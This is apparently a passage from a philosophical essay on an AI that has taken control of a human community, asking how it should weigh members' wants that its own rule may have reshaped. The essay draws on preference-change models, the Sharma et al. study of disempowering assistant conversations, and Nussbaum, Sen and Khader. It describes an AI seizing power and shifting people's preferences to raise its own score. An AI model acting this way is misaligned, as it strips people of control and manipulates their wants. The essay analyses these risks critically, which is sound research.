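Before the AI took control, the older member ranked self-rule first, the council second and full care last. After decades of full care, she ranked them in the reverse order. Suppose that the AI earns one point for each year she lives under her first choice, half a point for her second and nothing for her last. Each year of self-rule also loses the AI 0.2 points, because it uses up teaching and emergency help that could have satisfied other members' wants. Her ranking reverses after ten years of full care, but does not change if she lives under self-rule. The council is second in both rankings, so it always earns half a point a year, less than the 0.8 points the AI would earn from self-rule.

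Over sixty years, the totals are as follows.

| Standard | Self-rule throughout | Full care throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | 48 | 0 |
| Current wants | 48 | 50 |
| Final wants | 48 | 60 |

Self-rule scores 0.8 points a year on every standard. Full care scores nothing by her initial wants, because she ranked it last. By her current wants, it scores nothing for the first ten years and one point in each of the next fifty. By her final wants, it scores one point in each of the sixty years, including the ten when she wished she were living under something else.

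An AI that serves current wants does better with self-rule over any period shorter than fifty years, and better with full care over any longer one. For an AI that serves final wants, full care does better once the period is a little over ten years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can be in two cognitive states and the AI can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If her long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average the AI could achieve without it, then an AI that serves current wants and looks far enough ahead will cause the change. Here the average is 1 after the change and at best 0.8 without it. For an AI that expects to govern for centuries, the later gains will outweigh almost any initial unhappiness.

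Adding the years together requires assuming that getting her first choice is worth as much after her ranking changed as it was before. Her answers can't confirm this.

An informal version of the dilemma mentions only two possibilities, that an AI maximising people's future wants will reshape them and that one maximising their initial wants will lock them in. The community's numbers support the first and show why the second is worrying. The older member's initial wants would have given her self-rule, but a member born under full care ranks full care first as a child. If she hears her grandmother's stories at thirty and comes to prefer self-rule, an AI that serves her initial wants has no reason to act on her new preference. Asking her again every few years might not help, because a person who has spent her life under full care may ask for more of it. Someone, possibly the AI, also has to choose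 which date counts as "initial".

Carroll and colleagues show that the second half is also incomplete, because serving a person's initial wants can change the person too. They adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates the life. Judged by his initial wants, the AI should keep encouraging him indefinitely, even though he now gives every day of that life a score of −10. Similarly, a member might long to govern, then come to long for full care after years of disputes over drainage. If the AI strictly followed her initial wants, it would have to keep her at the meetings.

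The most cautious of the eight standards lets the AI act only if no version of the person would be worse off than if it had done nothing. In the community's case, what this permits depends almost entirely on what counts as doing nothing. If it means continuing full care, the member's later ranking rules out both the council and self-rule. If it means self-rule, her earlier ranking rules out the other two. If it means the council, each ranking rules out one of the alternatives. The standard therefore preserves whichever arrangement the AI treats as its starting point, though it would still allow changes that both rankings favour, such as better medicine.

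Two other standards refer to the wants people would have had if the AI had done nothing. Since this AI can't safely withdraw now, the comparison would have to be with a history in which it never took control. Those wants are hard to estimate even for the oldest members. Most of the young ones would never have been born in that history, so they would have no wants for the AI to consult.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to which preferences an AI should optimise. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and AI assistants might too. This is less reassuring for the community, because the AI, unlike a friend who gives bad advice, controls nearly everything that could lead a member to think differently.

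### Two proposals from 2026

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a person's preferences about how her own wants should change. *Constructive Alignment* focuses on these preferences. It accepts that AI systems will influence what people want, and proposes five limits on how the systems may do so, each with something to measure.

- **Inner coherence.** How far a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values recommend different actions. The AI may cause only a limited amount of such conflict over time.
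- **Reflective endorsement.** How much the person, looking back from the end of the period, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** How far her preferences have moved from where they would have been under some comparison policy. There is a cap on the gap at any one time and another on the total.
- **Epistemic integrity.** How mistaken she is about the facts on which her preferences depend. The AI must not make these mistakes worse, and may correct them if it has reliable evidence.
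- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** How much her own actions affect what can happen next. The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should preserve this influence.

The first two limits would do little for people who have adapted. A member may enjoy the ease of full care but still think of herself as somebody who looks after her neighbours. The AI could reduce that conflict by giving her real responsibilities or by getting her to stop seeing herself as responsible, and a measure of it would fall either way. The paper favours revising practical goals to serve deeper commitments, but the measure does not enforce this. Reflective endorsement shares a weakness with serving final wants, because people judge from the final state, and the older member would endorse her decades of full care.

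Bounded influence is more promising. In the earlier case of a community that gives up its powers in twenty small votes, comparing each year with the one before would show only slight changes. Comparing each year with an outside baseline would show the gap widening, and the AI would have to stop when the gap reached the cap. This requires a suitable baseline, and the paper allows different ones for different settings, such as a human tutor for an educational system. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention fails if people's existing preferences already contain the effects of discrimination or addiction. For the young members, a baseline of full care as usual would protect the very wants that are in doubt. A good course in self-government would also count as influence, so the cap would limit how much it could change them.

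Under the requirement about factual beliefs, the AI could correct a member who rejects self-rule because she thinks every self-governing town in history starved. The requirement explicitly covers factual error and leaves out moral disagreement, so it would not apply to a member who knew the history accurately and still thought that people should not govern themselves.

Within these limits, *Constructive Alignment* has the AI pursue an estimate of the person's true well-being, which includes objective parts of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Someone has to decide what those parts are, and how much influence or conflict is too much. The paper leaves these choices open and presents the scheme as a sketch, with no experiments to show whether an AI could keep within such limits.

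*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* starts from what a person can do about the systems that shape her choices. This includes whether she has meaningful options, understands their consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise her aims, and can take part in governing those systems. The more power an AI has to shape preferences, the less weight the theory gives to people's choices, and the more it requires disclosure, ways to contest decisions, reversibility, and measures of well-being that don't depend on the wants people express.

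Its main tool is a profile of each affected person or group, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational and spiritual well-being, the state of the planet, and changes in agency. An evaluator compares the profile with what would probably have happened otherwise. Some of the minimum standards are floors, meaning that gains elsewhere cannot make up for falling below them. The floors for agency include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, a way out, and the ability to appeal to a human.

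Full care would probably do very well on physical and financial well-being, and on emotional well-being if the members are as content as they say. It would fail the agency floors if they cannot leave, or if no human has the authority to hear an appeal. Their contentment would not change that result, so this proposal is much harder to satisfy by lowering people's expectations than any score based on wants.

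But the floors contain a judgement that the members may reject. The theory's defence against the charge of paternalism is that satisfying preferences is not neutral either, because it favours the institutions that produced them, and that value judgements are better stated openly, where people can contest them. Under the theory, a developer should not define the values of a consequential system alone, and democratic procedures should set the floors and weights. In the community, those procedures would have to draw on members whose preferences may already have adapted, and the AI would have to obey the result. The theory is a conceptual framework, with calibration and testing left to later research.

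### What people's conversations with AI show

Experiments on social media give some evidence of how automated systems affect people. *Constructive Alignment* cites one on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. But expressed emotion is not a lasting want, and neither study concerns an AI that supplies everything a person has.

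Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to do the reading. One model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

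- that the conversation could give the user false beliefs
- that the user was leaving moral judgements to the AI
- that the user was handing over actions that ought to express her own values, such as a message to a partner

The researchers also looked for signs in the same conversation that the harm had happened, such as regret over a message the AI had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
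|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076 percent (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe risk to moral judgements, or to actions | Each between 0.01 and 0.1 percent |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048 percent |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018 percent |
| Signs of a moral judgement that was not the user's own | None detected |

Severe cases are rare, but the rates vary widely by subject. Including moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the risks, compared with under 1 percent of conversations about software development. In some of the severe cases, the assistant confirmed stories of persecution or wrote romantic messages word for word, and the user returned for more instructions.

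The figures are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a match. Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues' most relevant result for the loop comes from more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because these signs often included regret.

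Approval was thus a reasonable warning only when people noticed that something had gone wrong. This is what one would expect if people's satisfaction depends partly on beliefs that the AI has helped to form. It does not show that the assistant caused the higher ratings by changing anyone's wants. Users rated whole conversations, those who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some may like to defer to an adviser, and might still want to after thinking it over.

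The study also tested whether Anthropic's training signals would push an assistant towards such answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would favour, to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so on this test the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

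### From conversations to a community

Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not match her values. This is different from losing control over the collective future. A member of the community who understood her circumstances perfectly, thought for herself and spent her days as she saw fit would not be disempowered in this sense, even if she had no say in collective decisions. A voter in a working democracy might be disempowered if she let a chatbot decide whom to vote for.

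The study suggests a possible path from the effects of single conversations to a later stage in which people lose their places in the institutions that run society. People may first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If those teams produce work that does not express their human members' values, and still win because they are faster or cheaper, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about. The study's data do not test this path, but it describes the later stage as more permanent and pervasive than anything in a single conversation.

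The study also covers separate conversations, so it cannot show whether a user came to want less over a year. The community's adaptation takes decades and may cross generations. The assistant also does not control what options its users have. A user whose chatbot tells her that her friends are against her can still call one of them, switch to another chatbot, or stop using chatbots. A governing AI can influence people through conversation, but it can also change what they want by deciding what is available to them.

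One finding does suggest that the community would be more at risk of harm than the average user. Signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where users treated the AI as an authority, were strongly attached to it or relied on it to function. These are correlations, and people in difficulty may both lean on an AI more and make more decisions they regret. But the members depend on their AI for food, medicine and every important decision, so nearly all of them would fit a description that applied to a small minority of Claude's users. A member who came to regret full care would have to complain to the AI that provides it.

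## Correcting for adaptation with a standard of human flourishing

In every approach so far, the AI starts from the members' own wants and decides which to trust, but decades of its rule may have distorted all of them. The AI could instead start from a view of what a decent human life contains, and count a member's want as diminished when the member settles for less. Several philosophers think that identifying harmful adaptation requires such a standard.

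### Why a correction seems to need a standard

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, argues for this by pointing out that many harmless changes of mind resemble the fox's. Children eventually stop wishing they could fly like birds, Nussbaum stopped wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and a man who stops growing at five feet four usually gives up on basketball stardom. These people stopped wanting what they found they could not have, without ever deciding to, and they are probably better off. Elster worried about cases like feudalism, which kept people from aspiring to political equality. Nussbaum says that to explain why adjusting to feudalism is worse than adjusting to one's height, he needs a theory of which goods people have a right to, and he does not offer one.

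The same problem arises in the community. Suppose one elderly member has stopped wishing for a seat on a council and another has stopped wishing to be a concert pianist. The two changes may feel alike and rest on equally poor reasoning. An AI that tries to revive only the first wish assumes that a say in public affairs matters to a life in a way that a concert career does not. Enoch's test would separate the two members if an injustice had shaped only one of the wants, but it also depends on a view about what people are entitled to.

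Even a fair procedure for correcting wants can rely on a moral standard. The utilitarians John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt proposed going by what people would want if they were better informed. Nussbaum observes that both had to add further conditions, such as a community of equals who are not intimidated by power and authority. Those conditions are moral ideals built into the procedure. She trusts her intuitions about what people need at least as much as her intuitions about what makes a procedure good.

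She also draws on the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, who argues that laws and institutions help to create people's preferences, so those preferences cannot justify the same laws. One of his examples is the endowment effect: people value an object more when they own it and might have to part with it than when they could buy it. The members have had full care for decades, so they may value it more than they would if it were one of three arrangements on offer. Keeping full care because they prefer it would favour whatever arrangement the AI happened to set up first.

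This argument applies only to correcting the preferences of members who have accurate information and still rank full care first. The AI needs no theory of the good life to correct a false belief, or to offer more to people who would take it, as Baber expects most deprived people would.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The standard in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) is a list of ten capabilities, drawn up by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A society is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen all ten up to some threshold, however rich it is. The threshold applies to each person separately, so a high average cannot make up for someone who falls below it. Nor can a society make up for neglecting one capability by doing well on the others.

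The table shortens her wording and applies each item to full care.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do | Under full care |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | Secure |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter | Secure |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, make her own sexual and reproductive choices | Secure if the AI leaves these choices to her |
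| Senses, imagination and thought | Use her mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression | Depends on the schools |
| Emotions | Love, grieve, feel gratitude and justified anger | Depends on whether she can be angry with the AI without fear |
| Practical reason | Form her own view of the good and plan her life critically | Secure for private plans at most |
| Affiliation | Live with others, keep her self-respect, count as anyone's equal | In doubt |
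| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature | Depends on how the AI uses land |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | Secure |
| Control over one's environment | Take part effectively in political choices; hold property and seek work on equal terms | Political part missing |

Two of these bear most directly on people who have lost power. *Practical reason* is the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. It includes liberty of conscience and religious observance. Under full care a member can decide to marry, convert or take up the cello, and can think hard about each. But the AI has settled the circumstances in which she plans, so her reflection can never change those circumstances.

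*Control over one's environment* has a political half and a material half. The political half covers free speech, free association and the ability to take part effectively in the choices that govern one's life, so a vote that changes nothing is not enough. The material half covers property, work in which people can use their judgement, and freedom from unwarranted search. An AI that read members' diaries to find out how their wants arose might therefore violate the material half while looking for evidence about the political half.

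Nussbaum makes capability the political goal and leaves the choice of functioning to each person. Her example is the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in political life but can support other citizens' right to vote. Having a right to vote that they never use does not violate their beliefs, as compulsory voting would. She would also respect people who choose a life under an authoritarian religion, provided they have certain basic opportunities and a secure way out.

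If a person has grown used to lacking one of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list and now prefers to lack it, Nussbaum gives that preference no weight in choosing basic political principles. She does count an equally habitual preference for having it. The AI could apply this rule without knowing anything about a member's childhood, which would spare the member the intrusive inquiry that Enoch warned about. But the rule treats a member who has rejected politics after careful thought the same as one who has merely given up.

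Critics object that dismissing the wants of people who already have little influence excludes them further. But Nussbaum rejects both the view that all existing preferences count equally and the view that none of them matters to what is good. She writes that people are "not a passive herd or flock", and that their reaching for something has some importance in itself. She expects her list to agree largely with what well-informed people would want, and treats that agreement as part of the case for it. Her argument for including political control would therefore be weaker if well-informed people who had lived both with and without it steadily preferred to be without it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never clearly explains what she means by an adaptive preference, although the idea is an important motivation for her work.

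### What the list says about full care

Full care does not satisfy the list because no member can take part in the decisions that govern the community. Better food, medicine or entertainment could not make up for this, and neither could the members' contentment. Ratti and Graves quote an essay in which Nussbaum says a society that overrides political liberties has given its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". She was writing about human governments, but her description also closely fits the conscientious zookeeper.

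Nussbaum anticipates the reply that the members do not care much about voting. She notes that many motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote and some would want to be paid to use it. She still holds that the right to vote is a matter of justice and riding without a helmet is not. On this view, the AI would learn nothing about what it owes the members by asking how much medicine they would give up for a council.

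The council is harder to judge. It gives the members real control over schools and common land, but over nothing else. Ratti and Graves point out that it is unclear where the threshold lies, and so whether this reaches it. Nussbaum deliberately leaves the details to each society's citizens, legislatures and courts. The community has none of these, so the AI would have to set the threshold itself unless it created some.

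Self-rule might also fail by Nussbaum's standard. If the AI withdraws its help and people die of treatable illnesses, the community gains political control but loses life and health. Nussbaum does not allow a gain in one capability to make up for a loss in another, so her list does not rank these two failures. She accepts that a society may have to set temporary priorities in practice, but a shortfall remains an injustice while it lasts. An arrangement in which the members govern themselves and keep the AI's doctors would satisfy the list. The AI did not include it among the three options, so Nussbaum's list, like Enoch's account, gives grounds to criticize the offer but not a member who chose full care.

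Letting people decline the functioning protects members who dislike politics, though less fully than it protects the Amish. Someone who stays away from the assembly still has to live with its decisions. Suppose the assembly takes over the harvest, manages it badly, and food runs short. A member who wanted no part in self-rule goes hungry with everyone else. She preferred a community in which the AI ran the harvest, and her freedom not to vote does not give her that. The AI could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing everyone enough food whatever the assembly decides, but the members would then have less at stake in deciding well.

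Since a right on paper is not enough, Nussbaum favours measures such as the Indian constitutional amendments that reserve a third of village council seats for women. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she says that a capability requires internal development as well as external opportunity, so the AI would owe a young member teaching and practice as well as a seat. Nussbaum (2014) says that the presence of capabilities in a society motivates people and keeps pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming. If she is right, a working assembly would affect the aspirations even of members who never attended it. Nobody has tested this causal claim on people in the members' position.

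Nussbaum separates justifying her list from implementing it. She thinks the list can be justified everywhere, but that outsiders should normally use only persuasion on a state that ignores it, because a state's sovereignty rests on its people's consent. The AI here is the government that withholds the capability rather than an outsider, so granting the members political control would change its own conduct, which is easier to defend than interfering with theirs.

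Nussbaum also explains why disempowered humans would be entitled to anything. Social contract theories base justice on an imagined agreement for mutual advantage among rough equals, none of whom can dominate the rest. Disempowered humans would have nothing to offer in such an agreement. John Rawls, the most influential recent philosopher in this tradition, held that animals are owed compassion but fall outside the theory of justice because they cannot reciprocate. People under a far more capable AI could end up in the same category. Nussbaum rejects the requirement of equality, since everyone begins life helpless and many people end it that way. She argues that people have a claim to support because of the dignity of their needs, and do not have to earn it by producing something. Disempowered humans could not, however, force an AI to act on this reasoning.

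### Whose diagnosis it is

An AI that adopted this list would be using a human standard, written by people who had not yet adapted to AI rule. This partly answers the worry that the AI would substitute its own idea of the good. But the AI would still have chosen this list from many human lists, and the young members never agreed to it.

Nussbaum faces a similar charge, that it is colonialist to tell a subordinated group that its preferences are adaptive. She replies by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had developed the mentality of a good servant in a country house. Britain had treated India as a house it owned, and most Indians had come to see the servants' quarters as their natural place. Nehru saw recognising this as the beginning of a search for independence.

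His example supports the diagnosis, but he was one of the people he described. A British governor could have said the same thing and concluded that Indians were not ready to rule themselves. The AI is in the governor's position. If it tells the members that their wants have shrunk, they can't easily tell whether it is preparing to hand over power or to justify keeping it for now. The diagnosis would carry less risk if the AI also transferred some power immediately, because it would then have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

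### Why Sen would not fix a list

Sen shares much of Nussbaum's view of adaptation but has always refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the right selection depends on its purpose, so a list for measuring poverty need not match one for writing a constitution. He also thinks each society should decide through public reasoning which capabilities matter and how much. According to Nussbaum, he suggests that democracy suffers when international debate endorses a set of central entitlements in advance.

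Nussbaum replies that promoting freedom in general is not a coherent aim, because freedoms conflict. A factory's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is good in itself but open to misuse, like male strength, which some men use to beat women. Nussbaum finds this inadequate because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She concludes that someone has to say which freedoms count. Leaving this open, she adds, is especially dangerous for women, since many traditions have thought it just to treat them as second-class citizens.

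The disagreement would matter most for the community if its members deliberated and then voted for full care. An AI that followed Sen would have reason to accept the result if the reasoning had been genuinely public. An AI that followed Nussbaum would not, because each member is entitled to political control, and a majority cannot vote it away for the rest.

But Sen's proviso is hard to meet, because members who cannot read the records, criticise the AI or hear opposing views are not reasoning in public. The AI would have to secure education, free speech and free association before it could trust the vote. Some critics conclude that Sen does rely on a standard, because his procedure treats certain capabilities as valuable before anyone has deliberated. If so, his standard is a much shorter list than Nussbaum's and is justified differently, on the grounds that members need these capabilities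 to decide anything for themselves, including whether to give them up.

### Khader's deliberative perfectionism

The philosopher Serene Khader, in her 2011 book on adaptive preferences, uses a standard of flourishing but has the helper and the people helped work out together what it means. Her subject is impoverished and oppressed women in the global South and the public institutions that try to help them. She defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

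- the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing
- the person formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing
- the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and by living under better conditions

Khader does not say that the conditions caused the preference, because she wants to avoid describing people as mere victims of circumstance. For her, the preference also need not be irrational or unconscious, and it can be fully the person's own. She thinks deprived people fail to want what is good for them only in some areas of life. A woman who accepts less food than her brothers may argue fiercely for her daughter's schooling, and a helper can build on that.

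Khader's idea of basic flourishing is perfectionist, because it applies whatever people want, but she keeps it vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it without agreeing on the reasons. It gives a helper grounds to suspect that a preference is adaptive. The helper and the people concerned then discuss what flourishing would mean in those people's lives and what prevents it, and together they choose the aim and the means of any change. Khader thinks this answers the charges of paternalism and cultural imperialism, because the helper does not arrive with a finished account of how others should live.

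It is unclear whether the members' desire for full care is adaptive under Khader's definition. If basic flourishing means health, safety, friendship and a reasonable education, the desire is consistent with it and so is not adaptive. If basic flourishing includes a say in collective decisions, the desire may meet all three conditions. Nussbaum's list settles this question in advance, but Khader's vaguer standard leaves it open. An AI that followed Khader would have to ask the members whether a person needs a share in governing to live well, and whether they would want one if it did not make them less safe.

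### Cudd's objections

The philosopher Ann Cudd recommended the book in a review but disputes several steps in its argument. Khader argues that calling adaptive preferences a lack of autonomy would encourage helpers to urge people to abandon their own value systems. Cudd thinks this infers what the preferences are from what would be harmful to recommend. Even if it is wrong to tell a woman to abandon her culture, the culture may still have made some of her wants less her own.

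Cudd also thinks that Khader's account leaves people dependent on outsiders. If nothing is wrong with their autonomy and the problem lies entirely in their conditions, thinking more independently cannot help them, and someone else has to step in. This is an awkward result for a theory of empowerment, but it would be accurate in the community, where only the AI can change the arrangement.

Another objection concerns people who choose rationally under bad conditions. Khader says that helpers should then change the conditions and leave the preference alone. Cudd asks why anyone should call such a preference adaptive when the only problem is the choice that the conditions force on people. The member who picks full care to keep her children alive is such a case, and Cudd's view seems to describe her more accurately.

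Khader and Cudd also disagree about microcredit, which lends small sums to poor people, often women, to start businesses. Khader denies that a bigger income empowers a woman if it provokes more violence at home, because she counts only gains in flourishing as empowerment. Cudd objects that this makes the woman's progress depend on how a violent man reacts. Cudd would raise the woman's income and act against the violence too.

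The same disagreement could arise over self-rule. The AI might say that self-rule would not empower the members, because people would fall ill and flourish less. But much of that illness would result from the AI's decision to withdraw its doctors. By Cudd's reasoning, an AI should not withhold power because of harms it could prevent while still granting that power.

Khader admits that her theory has trouble with people who still do not prefer to flourish after deliberating. Deliberation cannot help if the parties share no aim. Cudd suggests looking at the effects on others, since a person who accepts an oppressive arrangement may help keep it in place for everyone else. An older member may be entitled to give up politics for herself. But if her vote also keeps her granddaughter from ever governing, the AI has a reason to limit the vote's effect, and that reason does not depend on any view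 of what is good for the older woman. The same reason applies to a vote for a dangerous form of self-rule, which exposes the granddaughter to risks she did not choose.

### Deliberating with a party that nobody can refuse

Khader designed her procedure for human helpers. An aid worker may be richer and better educated than the women she meets, but she needs them to turn up. They can stay at home, mislead her, or wait for her funding to run out. The members of the AI's community cannot resist in these ways, because the AI feeds them, keeps the records and will still be there next year.

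An AI's skill in argument creates a separate problem. The third condition in Khader's definition is that a person might be persuaded to change her preference by examining it. A change of mind is useful evidence only if people tend to resist bad arguments. Suppose all the members want full care, but half of them would stop wanting it after honest scrutiny. A human facilitator who argues for a council persuades 60 percent of that half and 20 percent of the others, so 75 percent of the people she persuades had a preference that would not survive scrutiny. An AI persuades 95 percent and 90 percent, so the share is only about 51 percent, barely more than the half it started with.

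Being more truthful does not solve this, because an AI could persuade people by choosing which true things to mention. It could argue as successfully for full care as for a council, and either way the members would appear to have reflected carefully. The vagueness of Khader's standard then becomes a weakness, because it leaves the content of flourishing to the discussion, and whoever controls the discussion can supply that content. The AI could lead the members to agree to its own standard without noticing that it had done so.

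The AI could limit its role to answering factual questions and offer no opinion on the choice, while the members deliberated without it and the oldest described what governing had been like. That would bring the discussion closer to the one Khader has in mind. But the members would still guess at what the AI wanted, and some would give that answer to be safe. They would also be deciding under rules that the AI had written and could rewrite.

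The AI could do more by guaranteeing food and medicine before the discussion begins, whatever its outcome, so that the members risk less by disagreeing with it. This reverses the order in Khader's procedure, where the parties deliberate first and then change the conditions. A public commitment to Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities would give the members something to hold the AI to, even if they could not enforce it, unlike an agreement to promote flourishing in a sense still to be discussed.

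### Training AI systems towards flourishing

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from several universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic propose giving AI systems a positive aim of this kind. They argue that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on illness. A system can follow every rule and still flatter people or leave them dependent. They call for systems that are safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. For current systems, this would involve changes at each stage, such as choosing training text that shows people reasoning well together, and following users over months to see whether they become more capable.

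The paper distinguishes four families of theory about the good life, which identify well-being with happiness, the satisfaction of desires, a list of objective goods, or the exercise of human excellences. It does not choose between them, and would have AI systems draw on all four. The theories can disagree about the community. A contented member does well under full care if happiness is the measure, but perhaps badly if the list of objective goods includes autonomy. A system still has to decide what to do when the theories conflict, and the paper accepts that this is a choice of values that optimisation cannot make.

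Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that such a system could become paternalistic. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help her act on her own higher aims, from technocratic imposition, in which others define or enforce those aims for her. They model consented guidance on the work of a doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from superior knowledge but keeps the final choice. They leave open when a system may resist a person's requests and who has the standing to define flourishing.

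Most of their safeguards are meant to stop any single body from answering those questions for everyone:

- many overlapping centres of oversight, so that no one institution sets the values of every system
- public, revisable documents that state how a system should behave, written with the help of representative groups of citizens
- communities that write their own norms for the systems they use, and are free to split off or leave
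- a market in which people can choose among providers of different value settings

Two AI companies have done some practical work on the second of these safeguards. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to recruit a demographically representative group of about a thousand people, who drafted principles for an AI system. The model trained on those principles was less biased on several social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules where the public disagreed with them, but it rejected some proposals as too risky. In both cases the company decided how to use the results. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few of the institutions they describe have been tried at scale.

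These safeguards assume that there are several independent providers and overseers. A community can leave one provider only if another exists, and overlapping centres of oversight check one another only if none of them controls the rest. The members have a single AI. It could set up several advisers with different values and let each household choose among them, but it would own all of them. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves say that any centralised attempt to define the good life inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism. If they are right, an AI that has taken control cannot fix the problem by defining the good life more carefully, and would have to give up some of its control.

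Their proposals could have more effect before any loss of control, while people can still argue about what goes into an AI's training and reject the result. An AI that later kept only a little concern for people might also keep some of what it had learnt about how to express it, including the idea that people should write their own account of a good life. Nobody knows whether this training would last through such a change.

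One of the paper's measures would still be useful to the community. It distinguishes a system that works as a scaffold, which leaves a person better able to manage without it, from one that works as a crutch, which makes her dependent. For a member under full care, the AI could check whether she can do more without its help this year than last, and her contentment would not affect the result. The measure is based on the view that independence is good, and a member who is happy to be looked after may disagree.

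## How helpers misjudge people who say they are content

A member of the community who is happy to be looked after may be right that this life suits her. If the AI treated her contentment as a symptom, it would insult her and might take away something good. Aid workers, doctors and philosophers have misjudged people in this way, and research on disability shows why the mistake is hard to avoid. Helpers can also make the opposite mistake and believe that people are content because the belief is convenient, and an AI that has taken control would have a lot to gain from believing it.

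### Three ways to misread a want

Khader thinks helpers who look for adaptive preferences easily find them where there are none, and she describes three mistakes that lead to this.

One mistake is to read a forced choice as a deep preference. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) takes up Khader's point about widows like those in Sen's Bengal survey. A widow who gave her food to her children may have cared more about their hunger than her own, or may have counted on them to support her later. She preferred her own hunger to theirs when there was too little for everyone, which does not mean she preferred hunger to food. A helper who missed this might offer her lessons in self-respect instead of the extra food she needed.

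Helpers can also miss that a person is trading one good for another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, and she could lose her income and her physical safety. A helper who considers only her health may conclude that she doesn't value it, or that she can't stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd because the woman may just be choosing a later death from illness over an earlier one from hunger or violence, which makes it look like another forced choice. Still, it helps to ask what she is protecting, because the helper can then try to reduce the trade-off, for instance by securing her an income that doesn't depend on her husband's temper.

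The AI may have made this mistake when it shrank its school of self-government because few members enrolled. If it held the classes in the evening, when parents put their children to bed, moving the classes to the afternoon would have been a better test than cutting places.

Helpers also confuse difference with deprivation. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of sexual satisfaction but gives it up, with an asexual person, who thinks it unimportant and considers her life complete without it. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, so a helper who followed it might mistake the asexual person's contentment for resignation. In the community, an AI looking for political life might find no elections, parties or minutes, and overlook three old women who settle most of the quarrels and whose rulings people accept because they trust them.

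### Disability and the list of needs

In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued that capability theorists may confuse difference with deprivation when they judge disabled people's lives. As Begon sets out the argument, Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes bodily health and bodily integrity, so a physical disability looks like the absence of something every good life needs. A disabled life then ranks below a similar life without the disability. Anyone who prefers a lower-ranked life after her options have narrowed has an adaptive preference, so the theorist can dismiss a disabled woman's statement that she likes her life as a way of coping. But this dismissal assumes that her life is worse, and her statement should count as evidence on that question.

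Suppose an employer sends a woman to a remote village, and after ten years she says she prefers it to the city. Few people would call her preference a coping mechanism, because few assume that village life is worse. Many would call it one if she had instead lost the use of her legs and said after ten years that she preferred her new life. Barnes objects that this difference in treatment needs a justification other than the belief that disabled lives are worse.

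In *Confessions of a Bitter Cripple*, Barnes (2015) wrote that she had not expected to feel so angry when she began working on disability. When others treat a person's testimony as a symptom, that person can say little in reply, because any reply is only more testimony.

Begon finds similar circular reasoning in how Nussbaum justifies her list. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection, but she counts only those with reliable preferences, and she judges reliability partly by whether they value what is on the list. When someone persistently rejects an item, Nussbaum must either remove the item or exclude the person.

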